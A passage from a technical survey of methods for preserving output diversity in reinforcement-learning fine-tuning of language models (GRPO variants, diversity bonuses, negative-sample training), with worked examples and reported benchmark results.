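and an invalid response gets −1. With two valid methods, the rewards in the example are 0.64, 1.36 and −1, and the advantages are +0.19, +1.33 and −2.45. The six common solutions together push their method up by 1.12, a little less than the 1.33 for the other method.

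Anschel and colleagues used GAPO to train Qwen2.5 models to pick one item from a list of four to 12. Ordinary models choose unevenly. When asked to select a country from a list, ChatGPT-4o chose Japan 75% of the time. After GAPO, the Qwen models chose almost evenly from lists on topics they had not seen in training. Their answers to questions without a list also became more varied. When asked 500 times for one item from a category, such as a city or a celebrity, the 32-billion-parameter model gave 147 different answers on average, up from 24.

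The evidence for creative writing is weaker. Across eight short tasks, average embedding distance rose from 0.20 to 0.41, and variety in wording rose from 0.54 to 0.82. For poems, variety in wording rose from 0.73 to 0.93 but embedding distance only from 0.17 to 0.20, so the new poems said much the same things in different words. Anschel and colleagues checked for lost quality with maths, coding and knowledge tests, which gave mixed results and can't measure the quality of the stories and poems.

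Both methods need answers that repeat exactly, or a way to label answers that count as the same. Two essays or two full maths solutions almost never match word for word. If every response counts as its own outcome, IPS-GRPO multiplies all the rewards by the same number, normalisation cancels that factor, and the result is plain GRPO.

### Using the probability of the text

A developer can avoid labels altogether by rewarding text that is unlikely under the policy. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, did this for formal proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks every step. They found that GRPO almost never raised the probability of the least likely correct proofs in a group. Their unlikeliness reward ranks the $G$ rollouts from most likely (rank 0) to least likely and sets

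$$r_i=R_i\Big(1-0.25\,\frac{G-\text{rank}_i}{G}\Big)$$

where $R_i$ is 1 for a correct proof and 0 for a wrong one. In a group of eight, a correct proof earns 0.75 if it is the most likely rollout and 0.97 if it is the least likely. A wrong proof earns nothing, however unusual it is.

They trained a DeepSeek prover on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. Plain GRPO solved 7,860 of them during training, while the starting model solved 7,707 with the same number of attempts. The unlikeliness reward raised this to 8,023, and to 8,065 with two update passes over each batch. These runs also used a KL penalty five times as strong, but a control run with only the stronger penalty improved little on the starting model at large numbers of attempts. The runs with the unlikeliness reward were slightly less accurate with one or two attempts.

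Making two passes over each batch of proofs helped even without the new reward, and the model solved 8,008 theorems. He et al. explain that the first pass pushes the most likely proofs to the clipping limit, so the second works mainly on rarer ones. The second pass doubled the time for each update from 70 to 140 seconds, and writing and checking the proofs took about 120 seconds more.

In a larger run on 11,000 theorems, the full recipe reached a pass@128 of 88.8% on held-out problems, compared with 87.5% for DeepSeek's own reinforcement-learned prover and 83.1% for the starting model. On the standard miniF2F test, DeepSeek's prover scored slightly higher, with 51.2% against 50.6%.

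Uniform-correct policy optimisation (UCPO), from Lochab and colleagues, sets an explicit target, which is to give every correct response the same probability and wrong ones none. If $Z$ is the total probability of correct responses, $q$ is how the policy spreads it among them and $u$ is an even spread, UCPO maximises

$$\log Z-\tau\,D_{\text{KL}}(u\,\|\,q)$$

With $u$ and $q$ in this order, the penalty gives every correct response equal weight. Reversing them turns the penalty into an entropy bonus over correct responses, whose gradient weights each response by its current probability, so rare responses have little effect on the gradient.

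In practice, UCPO takes the $n$ correct rollouts in a group and shares out their combined advantage again. If $\hat q_i$ is rollout $i$'s share of their total probability and $A^+$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage, then

$$A_i=nA^+\left[\frac{1-\tau}{n}+\tau\,\frac{1/\hat q_i}{\sum_j 1/\hat q_j}\right]$$

Suppose that each of the six common solutions in the example is four times as likely as the other correct one, and $\tau=0.5$. The common solutions each get an advantage of +0.32, and the other correct one gets +0.72. The wrong rollout stays at −2.65, and the advantages of the correct rollouts still add up to 2.65.

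Lochab and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 competition problems and averaged the results over five maths benchmarks:

| Model | Single attempt, GRPO | Single attempt, UCPO | pass@64, GRPO | pass@64, UCPO | pass@64, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
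| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% | 72.4% |

UCPO's headline result is on the 2024 AIME competition, where it raised the distilled 7B model's pass@64 from 70% to 80%, or three more problems out of 30. Qwen2.5-7B gained more, going from 43.3% to 56.7%. But an entropy-based bonus on the advantage matched UCPO with the first model and did better with the second, at 60%.

UCPO leads more clearly in the variety of its correct solutions. Lochab and colleagues measured the share of equations in a correct solution that appear in no other correct solution to the same problem. This share averaged 0.215 after UCPO, 0.182 after GRPO and 0.181 after training with the entropy-based bonus. The bonus nearly matched UCPO on pass@64 but did not make correct solutions more varied than GRPO did. However, the measure can count two solutions as different when they use the same method but arrange the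 algebra differently.

A low probability doesn't always mean a new method. If two solutions are 1,000 tokens long and their average log-probabilities per token differ by 0.01, one is about 22,000 times as likely as the other. Under UCPO's formula as written, almost the whole redistributed share would then go to the least likely solution, which may only be the longest or the most oddly worded. The formula limits this effect, because with seven correct rollouts and $\tau=0.5$ no solution can receive more than 57% of the total. The ranks used by He and colleagues limit it too, since they depend only on the order of the solutions' probabilities.

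### MARA's target

Mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA) also uses probabilities, but it takes them from the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues start from the best policy under a KL penalty, which keeps the reference model's odds between equally rewarded answers. They choose an anchor $z$, a good response that the reference model finds likely. Any other response $y$ whose reward is above a threshold then gets

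$$R'(y)=R(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Responses below the threshold keep their original reward.

If two equally good answers have reference probabilities of 0.30 and 0.003, and $\beta=0.01$, the rarer one gets an extra reward of 0.046, as in the earlier calculation for odds of 100 to 1. This makes the two answers equally likely at the optimum.

This calculation fails if GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. If that deviation stayed at 0.33, the division would turn the extra 0.046 into 0.14, three times what is needed, and the optimum would favour the rare answer by more than 10,000 to 1. A developer who uses MARA with GRPO should therefore leave out the division or calculate the bonus after dividing.

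The bonus also changes which policy is best but does little to help training reach it. At the start, the update signals in Sinha and colleagues' equation are 0.209 for the common answer and 0.002 for the rare one, so the gap between their probabilities widens at first. The rare answer also appears in only about 5% of groups of 16. MARA should work better when the starting model already samples the rare answer fairly often.

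GX-Chen and colleagues report that their method improves quality and diversity in both language models and models that design molecules, whether it uses forward or reverse KL. It needs no external measure of diversity. Like UCPO, though, it is designed to give every good response equal probability, so an approach that the policy can write up in a thousand ways would still get a hundred times the probability of one it can write up in ten.

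### Grouping responses by meaning

Exact counts and probabilities don't capture what a reader would call different in essays, stories and general conversation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier to decide whether two responses mean the same thing. Its method, DARLING, multiplies each response's quality reward by a diversity score, the share of the other responses in its group that mean something different.

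If the wrong solution in the example also differs from all the others, each common solution differs from two of the other seven, so its reward is $1\times2/7=0.29$. The other correct solution keeps its full reward of 1, and the wrong one gets 0. DARLING subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by its standard deviation, so the advantages are −0.05 for each common solution, +0.66 for the other correct one and −0.34 for the wrong one.

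Li, Zhang and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 real chat prompts, using eight rollouts per prompt and a separate reward model to score quality. The table compares DARLING with GRPO and with He and colleagues' unlikeliness reward.

| Model and measure | Start | GRPO | Unlikeliness | DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: distinct responses (NoveltyBench) | 5.28 | 2.08 | 3.53 | 5.49 |
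| Llama 3.1 8B: win rate (AlpacaEval) | 31.9% | 48.7% | 45.6% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: creative-writing rating (EQ-Bench) | 636 | 659 | 724 | 905 |
| Llama 3.3 70B: distinct responses | 2.95 | 2.31 | 3.15 | 4.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B: win rate | 44.6% | 73.3% | 69.5% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B: creative-writing rating | 737 | 1261 | 1346 | 1531 |

DARLING kept or increased the starting model's variety and also had the highest quality scores, as judged by language models on both tests. The diversity result deserves some caution because DARLING's classifier was trained on the same human annotations as NoveltyBench's classifier, so a model trained to score well on one will tend to score well on the other. The gains in wording variety and quality ratings don't depend on the shared annotations.

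Much of the gain in diversity came from dropping the division by the standard deviation. DARLING's 8B model gave 5.49 distinct responses without the division and 3.35 with it. A reward model's scores are noisy, and the division magnifies the noise when a group's scores are close together. Dropping the division from plain GRPO raised distinct responses only from 2.08 to 2.28, so the diversity score was necessary too.

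For maths, Llama 3.3 70B labelled pairs of solutions as the same or different, and a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on those labels. Averaged over four competition benchmarks, Qwen3-4B reached 26.9% single-attempt accuracy and 61.0% pass@128 with DARLING, compared with 23.4% and 53.4% with GRPO. With Qwen3-14B, the gains over GRPO were 1.9 and 10.2 points. Gains on both measures are good evidence that rewarding different solutions helped the policy explore, though pass@k doesn't measure how many methods the policy kept.

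### Rewarding new final answers

In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) count two maths solutions as different only if their final answers differ. This takes little compute, because an ordinary checker can compare answers and the models they tested gave fewer than 50 different answers per problem on average. They want to find correct answers to problems the policy hasn't solved yet, but they found that GRPO narrows the range of answers even on those problems. Groups with no correct answer give GRPO no signal, so the narrowing must spread from problems the policy has solved.

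Song and colleagues' first bonus rewards answers that have been rare over the whole run. If the policy has given answer $a$ to a problem $N$ times, the method adds a multiple of $\min(1,\sqrt{1/N})$ to the advantage. This term is 1 the first time, 0.5 the fourth time and 0.1 the hundredth. Both models solved more training problems with the bonus, but test results didn't improve consistently. Song and colleagues suspect that it sends the policy back to answers the checker has already marked wrong.

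Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus the first three times it appears and a negative one after the fourth. This version beat GRPO on test problems with both models and had the best pass@k of the history-based bonuses in most settings.

Another version, Batch, ignores history and penalises a rollout for sharing its answer with others in the current group:

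$$b_i=-\frac1n\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbf 1\{a_i=a_j\}$$

Batch, which penalises repeated answers, solved fewer problems during training but had the better pass@k for large $k$ at the end. A bonus of 1 for each unique answer brought no meaningful improvement.

In the group of eight, all seven correct solutions reach the same final answer, so each gets a penalty of 0.75 multiplied by the bonus's weight. The wrong solution gets no penalty. The bonus therefore shifts the rewards slightly in favour of the wrong solution, and it doesn't distinguish between the two correct methods.

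Measurements from a trained Qwen model fit this. On problems it had solved during training, eight samples contained 2.28 different answers after either GRPO or Batch. On unsolved problems, they contained 4.81 after GRPO and 5.39 after Batch. All the added variety was therefore in wrong answers. This variety can help a policy find its first correct answer to a hard problem, but it doesn't preserve a second way of solving an easy one.

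### The same group under six rules

The next table applies each rule to the group of eight, assuming that the six common solutions are the most likely rollouts and the other correct solution is the least likely. It divides DARLING's advantages by the standard deviation to put them on the same scale as the others.

| Rule | Each common correct solution | The other correct solution | The wrong solution |
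|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| UCPO | +0.32 | +0.72 | −2.65 |
| Unlikeliness reward | +0.03 to +0.57 | +0.79 | −2.58 |
| GAPO | +0.19 | +1.33 | −2.45 |
| DARLING | −0.20 | +2.48 | −1.27 |
| IPS-GRPO | −0.29 | +2.60 | −0.87 |

With UCPO and the unlikeliness reward, the common method still gains more in total than the rare one, so narrowing slows but doesn't reverse. GAPO roughly balances the two. DARLING and IPS-GRPO shift probability from the common method to the rare one, and they push the wrong answer's probability down less. Developers have reason to prefer a gentler rule if their model still makes many mistakes, and can use a stronger one if it is accurate but repetitive.

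The rules also differ when all eight rollouts are correct. UCPO does nothing, because there is no advantage to share out. He et al. skip such groups, and Song et al. set their history-based bonuses to zero. IPS-GRPO, GAPO and DARLING still train on them. If seven solutions share a method and one uses another, IPS-GRPO and GAPO both give the seven an advantage of −0.38 and the one an advantage of +2.65, the same values as if the seven were wrong.

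Rewarding difference can restore variety on problems the policy has mastered, but it makes errors in the measure of difference more harmful. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels any rescaling of the rewards, so when every answer in a group is correct, a bonus of 0.01 for a trivial change of wording would affect training as much as the difference between right and wrong does in other groups.

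### Adding, multiplying and gating

A diversity bonus can also reward nonsense. Suppose seven rollouts give the same correct solution and the eighth is gibberish. If the algorithm normalises the quality and diversity scores separately and then adds them, each correct rollout gets $0.38-0.38=0$ and the gibberish gets $-2.65+2.65=0$. The only wrong response is also the only different one, so the two scores cancel and the policy learns nothing. With a slightly larger weight on diversity, the policy would learn to write gibberish.

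Multiplying avoids this because a wrong answer's reward of zero stays at zero. But when Li, Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on chat prompts, adding did almost as well, with 5.23 distinct responses and a 53.2% win rate, against 5.49 and 55.2% for multiplying. Adding is less risky on chat prompts because a reward model gives graded scores, and a response can differ from its group without being bad.

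Multiplying quality by diversity works only if quality scores are never negative. If a poor response scores −2, its reward stays at −2 when it is unique but rises to −0.5 when its diversity score is 0.25. The policy would then learn to repeat its bad answers. Reward models often give negative scores, so a developer should shift or rescale them first.

The policy can also exploit a crude measure of difference. Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced their classifier with the share of four-word sequences that appear in no other response in the group. On chat prompts, quality held up, but the 8B model gave only 3.59 distinct responses. On maths, single-attempt accuracy fell to 22.5%, below GRPO's 23.4%. The policy had earned the bonus by switching languages or adding remarks about how hard the problem was, which produced new word sequences without changing the solution method.

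Song and colleagues guard against a similar exploit. Their bonus depends on the final answer, so a policy could get it by writing the usual reasoning and then changing the number at the end. They therefore exclude the answer's tokens from the update, so that the bonus reinforces only the reasoning that led to the answer.

A gate rewards diversity only when a response is good enough. UCPO and MARA do this by limiting the redistribution or the bonus to good responses, and so do the other methods that give wrong answers nothing. For tasks with graded scores, *Forty Shades of Blue*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, sets a separate quality threshold for each prompt, using a frozen model as the reference. Its method, MODA, trains one policy to behave differently under different numbered labels in the prompt. The gate is meant to stop the policy from earning the bonus with language switching, padding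 or irrelevant answers.

The quality threshold is hard to set. If it is low, a mediocre story that barely passes can earn the full diversity bonus and may beat a better one. If it is high, it excludes unusual stories that the reward model underrates, perhaps only because they are unfamiliar. Multiplying quality by diversity also lets a weaker story win, since one with quality 0.6 and diversity 1 earns more than one with quality 0.9 and diversity 0.5.

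A gate also can't ensure that the difference it rewards matters. In an example from DARLING, a user asks for one shop that sells leather wallets and says that reasons aren't needed. Before training, the 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. Afterwards it named three different shops in four attempts and gave a long justification each time. Li, Zhang and colleagues count the two answers that name the same shop as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ. But the user had said reasons weren't needed, so only the change of shop is clearly useful.

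### Emotional arcs and story openings

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, another ICML 2026 workshop paper, tests whether this kind of training preserves variety that nobody thought to measure. It looks at the emotional arcs of stories and the ways they open. Both still collapsed in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. The researchers tentatively attribute this to a preference signal that implicitly favours certain arcs and openings, a bias that training then amplifies.

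That could happen under the multiplication rule. Suppose seven stories in a group end hopefully and one ends bleakly, all eight have different subjects, and the reward model scores the hopeful ones 0.8 and the bleak one 0.6. A classifier that sorts stories by subject gives each a diversity score of 1, so the rewards stay at 0.8 and 0.6, and training makes the bleak ending less likely. A classifier that sorted them only by ending would reduce the reward for each hopeful story to $0.8\times1/7=0.11$ and leave the bleak one at 0.6, so training would make the bleak ending more likely.

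A gate wouldn't help in the first case, because all eight stories may pass it and be scored as different while the policy settles on one kind of ending. Similarly, Li and colleagues object in *Narrative Flattening* that measures based on words and embeddings don't specify which narrative properties are worth preserving. Someone who cares about endings, openings or point of view has to include them in the measure of difference, and check other properties that the measure leaves out.

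The workshop result is a reason to doubt claims that a method preserves diversity in general, but it doesn't show that the methods fail to preserve the specific kinds of diversity they measure.

### Cost and choice

Methods based on probabilities or counts add almost no computation, since training already computes the probabilities and a program can count the answers. Lochab and colleagues report that UCPO trains about as fast as GRPO. Judging meaning takes more computation because the judge compares responses in pairs. A group of eight has 28 pairs, and a group of 16 has 120. DARLING's setting of 32 prompts per batch and eight rollouts each requires up to 896 comparisons per update. Comparing each response with one example of each meaning found so far would require fewer.

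This is why DARLING uses a small trained classifier instead of calling a large model each time. However, the policy can learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes over thousands of training steps. Developers should regularly read the responses that earn the largest bonuses and keep at least one measure of diversity out of the reward.

GAPO is the best-tested of these rewards for tasks where a checker can label the mode of each correct answer. It came closest to matching Re:Max's replay on ModeBench, and it still reinforces common correct answers in the worked group. UCPO suits maths problems where the checker reports only whether an answer is correct, though its weights may favour unusual wording over new methods. The best evidence for the unlikeliness reward comes from formal proof, where users can sample hundreds of attempts and use software to find a valid one.

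DARLING has the strongest results for open-ended writing, provided its classifier recognises the differences readers care about. Song and colleagues' bonuses are meant for a policy that keeps giving the same few wrong answers to questions it can't yet solve.

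## What penalising bad samples does to diversity

A GRPO update makes the better rollouts in a group more likely and the worse ones less likely. A developer can change the balance between these two effects, or train with only one. In this section, a negative sample is a rollout with a low reward, which in most of these experiments means a wrong answer. The next section covers another kind of negative sample, generic prose used as a counterexample.

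### Training on right or wrong answers alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested the two effects separately in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. *Positive sample reinforcement* updates the policy only on correct rollouts, each with a reward of +1, and *negative sample reinforcement* updates it only on wrong ones, each with a reward of −1. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with eight rollouts per problem. The table shows the percentage of test problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in one attempt and within 256 attempts.

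| Training | MATH, 1 | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 | AIME 2025, 256 | AMC23, 1 | AMC23, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| Positive only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Negative only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

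Negative-only training raised single-attempt accuracy almost as much as GRPO did, even though it never reinforced a correct answer. With 256 attempts it matched or beat the starting model on all three tests. Positive-only training did about as well with one attempt but gained less from further attempts. Zhu and colleagues report that it fell below the starting model beyond eight attempts. On MATH it did so between two and four attempts, while on AIME 2025 it stayed within a point of the starting model from eight attempts to 128.

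Token entropy on the test problems followed the same pattern. It dropped quickly under positive-only training and stayed close to the starting model's level under negative-only training. Under GRPO and PPO it was between the two, and it rose slightly late in the PPO run.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length, turned off. Negative-only training raised its single-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0% and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, close to the 94.5% it scores with thinking on. Positive-only training gave no improvement and lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23.

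The difference between positive-only and negative-only training is large and has few confounds. The comparison with GRPO is more confounded, because the GRPO runs used a small KL penalty and the single-sign runs had none. The gap between negative-only training and the starting model on AIME 2025 is only two problems out of 30. Pass@k also doesn't measure how many ways of solving a problem the model retained.

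### What one update does to a rare answer

Zhu and colleagues explain their results through the logits. Suppose the policy samples token $s$, which has probability $\pi_s$. Training changes the logits so as to raise $R\pi_s$, where $R$ is +1 in a correct response and −1 in a wrong one. Since $\pi_s=e^{z_s}/\sum_v e^{z_v}$, the derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial \pi_s}{\partial z_s}=\pi_s(1-\pi_s),\qquad \frac{\partial \pi_s}{\partial z_v}=-\pi_s\pi_v\quad(v\ne s)$$

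and each logit moves by $R$ times its derivative, multiplied by the learning rate. A reward therefore raises the sampled token's logit and lowers all the others, including those of other correct tokens. A penalty lowers the sampled token's logit and raises each of the others in proportion to its probability.

The next table applies these formulas to an example that is not in the paper. A wrong token has probability 0.50, a common correct one 0.40 and a rare correct one 0.10, and the learning rate is 1. Penalising the wrong token changes the three logits, in that order, by −0.25, +0.20 and +0.05. Rewarding the common correct token changes them by −0.20, +0.24 and −0.04.

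| | Start | After penalising the wrong token | After rewarding the common right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong token | 0.50 | 0.396 | 0.404 |
| Common right token | 0.40 | 0.497 | 0.502 |
| Rare right token | 0.10 | 0.107 | 0.095 |
| Odds of common over rare | 4.00 | 4.65 | 5.29 |

Penalising a bad sample slightly raises the probability of a rare token, while rewarding a common token lowers it. But the penalty raises the common token's probability far more than the rare one's, so in both cases the common token becomes even more likely relative to the rare one.

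In training, Zhu and colleagues use the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, as GRPO does. This removes the factor $\pi_s$ from the derivatives and makes the changes larger. The odds would then rise to 5.4 after the penalty and 8.1 after the reward.

### The same average with less noise

Zhu and colleagues define positive-only training as maximising $Z$, the total probability of a correct response, and negative-only training as minimising $1-Z$, the total probability of a wrong one, so the two have the same goal. With unlimited fresh samples, both methods would push the policy in the same direction and narrow it equally. Zhu and colleagues don't discuss this equivalence, but it means the gap in their results must come from finite sampling and from details such as clipping and taking several steps per batch.

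Updates vary more from sample to sample under positive-only training than under negative-only training. In the three-token example, using the probability ratio, a single random rollout raises the log-odds of the common right token over the rare one by 0.15 on average under either method. Under negative-only training, the change is +0.30 if the rollout is wrong and zero otherwise. Under positive-only training, it is +0.70 if the policy samples the common token, −1.30 if it samples the rare one and zero if it samples the wrong one, so the standard deviation is about four times as large. These swings can give one right answer a lead by chance, which the feedback loop then enlarges.

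Positive-only training also keeps updating the policy on problems it has already mastered. If all eight rollouts are correct, each still gets a reward of +1, and the policy shifts towards whichever answers it happened to sample. GRPO gives every rollout in such a group an advantage of zero, and negative-only training has no incorrect answers to penalise.

Zhu and colleagues propose Weighted-REINFORCE, which multiplies the reward for correct rollouts by 0.1 and leaves the penalty for incorrect ones at full strength. On MATH, it had the best or joint-best score at every number of attempts up to 64. Unlike negative-only training, it did not get noticeably worse after hundreds of steps.

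### Other models and longer runs

Penalties alone worked less well when Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, using *DAPO* as the comparison. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on only positive or only negative samples raised the reward, though less than training on both. With a Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, either kind alone made the model worse. Qwen3-8B-Base guessed answers without reasoning after positive-only training and produced garbled text after negative-only training.

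Negative-only training may have been less stable for Tang and colleagues because they took 16 updates per batch, while Zhu and colleagues took four. The starting model probably matters more than the number of updates. Penalising a sample moves probability to whatever else the model finds likely, so it helps only if those alternatives are good.

In the same experiments, positive-only training shortened responses and negative-only training lengthened them. Tang and colleagues also measured the share of short token sequences in each rollout that had never appeared earlier in the run. This share was highest under negative-only training and lowest under positive-only training. They take this as evidence that penalties help a model discover new reasoning, but garbled text also contains many new sequences, so a high share could reflect either new reasoning or degraded output.

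They next trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with either the positive or the negative advantages multiplied by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5. Only the ratio of positive to negative weight mattered, and validation accuracy was highest when correct rollouts had half the weight of wrong ones.

The effect of a penalty also depends on which token it applies to. Penalising a token that the policy considered likely raised entropy, and penalising an unlikely one lowered it, in line with the rule behind OPEFO. Tang and colleagues' method, A3PO, therefore starts by doubling the advantage on the likeliest 20% of tokens in wrong rollouts and the least likely 20% in correct ones, then phases out the extra weight over 200 steps. On Qwen3-8B-Base, A3PO averaged 48.7% over five benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for DAPO and 45.3% for Weighted-REINFORCE. For every method, the researchers reported the checkpoint that did best on those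 same benchmarks, so all these scores are somewhat inflated.

The extra weight was removed because it worsened a mismatch that can make training collapse. Developers usually generate rollouts with one program and compute updates with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Negative samples widened this mismatch, and heavier penalties widened it further. Keeping the extra weight throughout lowered the average on three maths benchmarks from 53.2% to 51.8%.

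Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, are more optimistic about long runs. They derive the formula behind the covariance account of entropy, in which a token's logit changes on average in proportion to its probability times its advantage minus the policy's average advantage. From this they describe two stages of training. In the exploitation stage, the policy mostly samples a common good token and a common bad one, so the good one gains probability while the probability of a better but rare token barely changes. In the exploration stage, the common good token is close to its maximum probability. If the policy then samples the better token, the common one counts as below average and starts to lose probability.

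The second stage depends on the rare token earning a higher reward than the common one, as it does in their simulations. If both always lead to a correct answer, they earn the same reward, and neither can raise the average above the other's. Longer training might therefore recover a better method that the policy had rarely used, but this account gives no reason to expect it to recover an equally good one.

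Yao and colleagues suggest prolonging training by keeping only GRPO's negative advantages, a variant they call GRPO-N. One attraction is that GRPO-N does not reinforce correct rollouts, whereas GRPO reinforces everything in them, including any faulty code that the model wrote and later repaired. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in 256 attempts.

| Model and test | Start | GRPO | GRPO-N |
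|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC 2023 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 88.0 | 72.6 | 72.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AMC 2023 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AIME 2025 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 26.7 |

With the Llama model, GRPO-N kept more of the starting model's range than GRPO did but still lost some. On MATH-500 it offered no protection, which is hard to reconcile with Zhu and colleagues' result for the same model on the full MATH test. The starting model's scores also differ a lot between the two papers, so answers may have been graded differently. The experiments support the claim that penalties reduce the loss of range, mainly with Qwen models, but not the general claim that penalties preserve everything the starting model could do.

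### Wrong answers that are nearly right

A penalty can also lower the probability of correct answers. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this effect one question at a time in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. For each question, they took a group of eight rollouts, made a single GRPO update and recorded how much the probability of the correct rollouts changed. They restored the original model before the next question.

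For some questions the correct rollouts became barely more likely, and for others they became less likely. Deng and colleagues call this *lazy likelihood displacement*. When they removed the penalties and kept the rewards, the gains in likelihood were several times as large on most of these questions.

Wrong rollouts can share correct steps with right ones, so penalising them can discourage those steps too. For example, one problem asks how many odd numbers less than 30 are prime. A wrong rollout lists the primes correctly but stops its list of odd numbers at 27, so it misses 29 and answers eight instead of nine. GRPO gives every token in that rollout the same penalty, including the tokens in the correct steps. Another penalised rollout gave the right answer in the wrong format.

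GRPO's normalisation makes this worse on problems the policy almost always solves. It penalises a rollout most heavily when it is the only wrong one in its group, and a wrong rollout on such a problem is quite likely to contain mostly sound steps.

Removing penalties altogether lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average on five benchmarks from 41.1% with GRPO to 39.8%. Deng and colleagues' method, NTHR, instead reduces the penalty on particular tokens. It compares the model's internal representations of each token in a wrong rollout with those in the group's correct rollouts, and softens the penalty where the similarity suggests that it would make the correct rollouts less likely. This raised the average to 41.9% for that model and from 33.9% to 36.3% for Qwen2.5-3B. These are modest gains on small models with one response per problem, and the study didn't measure diversity.

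Displacement could still matter for diversity, because a rare method may be less reliable. Suppose the policy solves a problem 60% of the time overall, but only 40% of the time with an unusual method. Under Yao and colleagues' formula, the token that starts the unusual method loses probability on average, even though the method sometimes works. Penalising only the mistake itself would avoid this, but a grader that checks only the final answer can't locate the mistake.

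### Checkers that can only reject

Sometimes a rejection is more trustworthy than a pass. A program that fails a unit test has a bug, while one that passes a handful of public tests may still be wrong. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured how large this asymmetry is for responses from Qwen3-4B:

| Test and checker | Rejected responses that were wrong | Passed responses that were wrong | Wrong responses that the checker caught |
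|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, public tests | 100% | 21% | 91% |
| TACO, public tests | 100% | 65% | 88% |
| ZebraLogic, constraint checks | 100% | 73% | 35% |
| OlympiadBench, the model checking itself | 96% | 46% | 13% |

GRPO would reinforce any wrong response that passes. Negative-only policy optimisation (NOPO) trains only on rejected responses, with two safeguards against penalising them too strongly. The first weakens the penalty as a response becomes less likely. The penalty is proportional to $2u^\beta/(1+u^\beta)$, where $u$ is the response's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and $\beta$ is a constant. This factor starts at 1 and, with $\beta=1$, falls to 0.18 once the response is ten times less likely than under the reference model.

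The second safeguard multiplies the penalty by the share of the group that passed. When every rollout fails, NOPO applies no penalty, because there is no passing rollout to indicate where the probability should go instead. The next table compares NOPO with the other negative-only methods for one wrong rollout in a group of eight.

| Rollouts that passed | Zhu and colleagues | GRPO-N | NOPO, before the first safeguard |
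|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 1 | 2.65 | 0.88 |

Negative-only training, as Zhu and colleagues define it, applies the full penalty to groups in which every sample failed. This may contribute to the method's decline in long runs. In Xu and colleagues' ablation on programming problems, weighting the penalty by the share of a group's samples that passed worked better than both negative-only training and NOPO without the weight.

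On CodeContests, NOPO solved 67.0% of problems in 512 attempts, compared with 63.6% for Weighted-REINFORCE, 51.1% for the starting model and 48.5% for GRPO. NOPO also raised pass@16 from 22.9% to 32.1% on Codeforces, a set of problems not used in training. But with a single attempt on CodeContests, NOPO solved 26.9% of problems and GRPO solved 37.2%. NOPO therefore suits users who can generate many programs and have a good way to pick the working one.

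GRPO did poorly partly because it rewarded incorrect programs, so this comparison doesn't show how well rewards work with a reliable checker. NOPO also needs a checker that catches many errors. GRPO did slightly better than NOPO on OlympiadBench, where Qwen3-8B caught only 9% of its own wrong answers.

### Good answers marked wrong

Product recommendation has the opposite problem, because the rejections are unreliable. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that recommend a user's next purchase by generating a short code for a product. GRPO samples 16 products and, if the one the user actually chose is among them, rewards it and penalises the other 15.

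On a dataset of office products, this raised a standard score for the top ten recommendations from 11.6% to 12.6%. But the share of cases in which the user's next purchase appeared among the top 500 products fell from 52.8% to 47.7%. This share fell on all five datasets, though only slightly on some.

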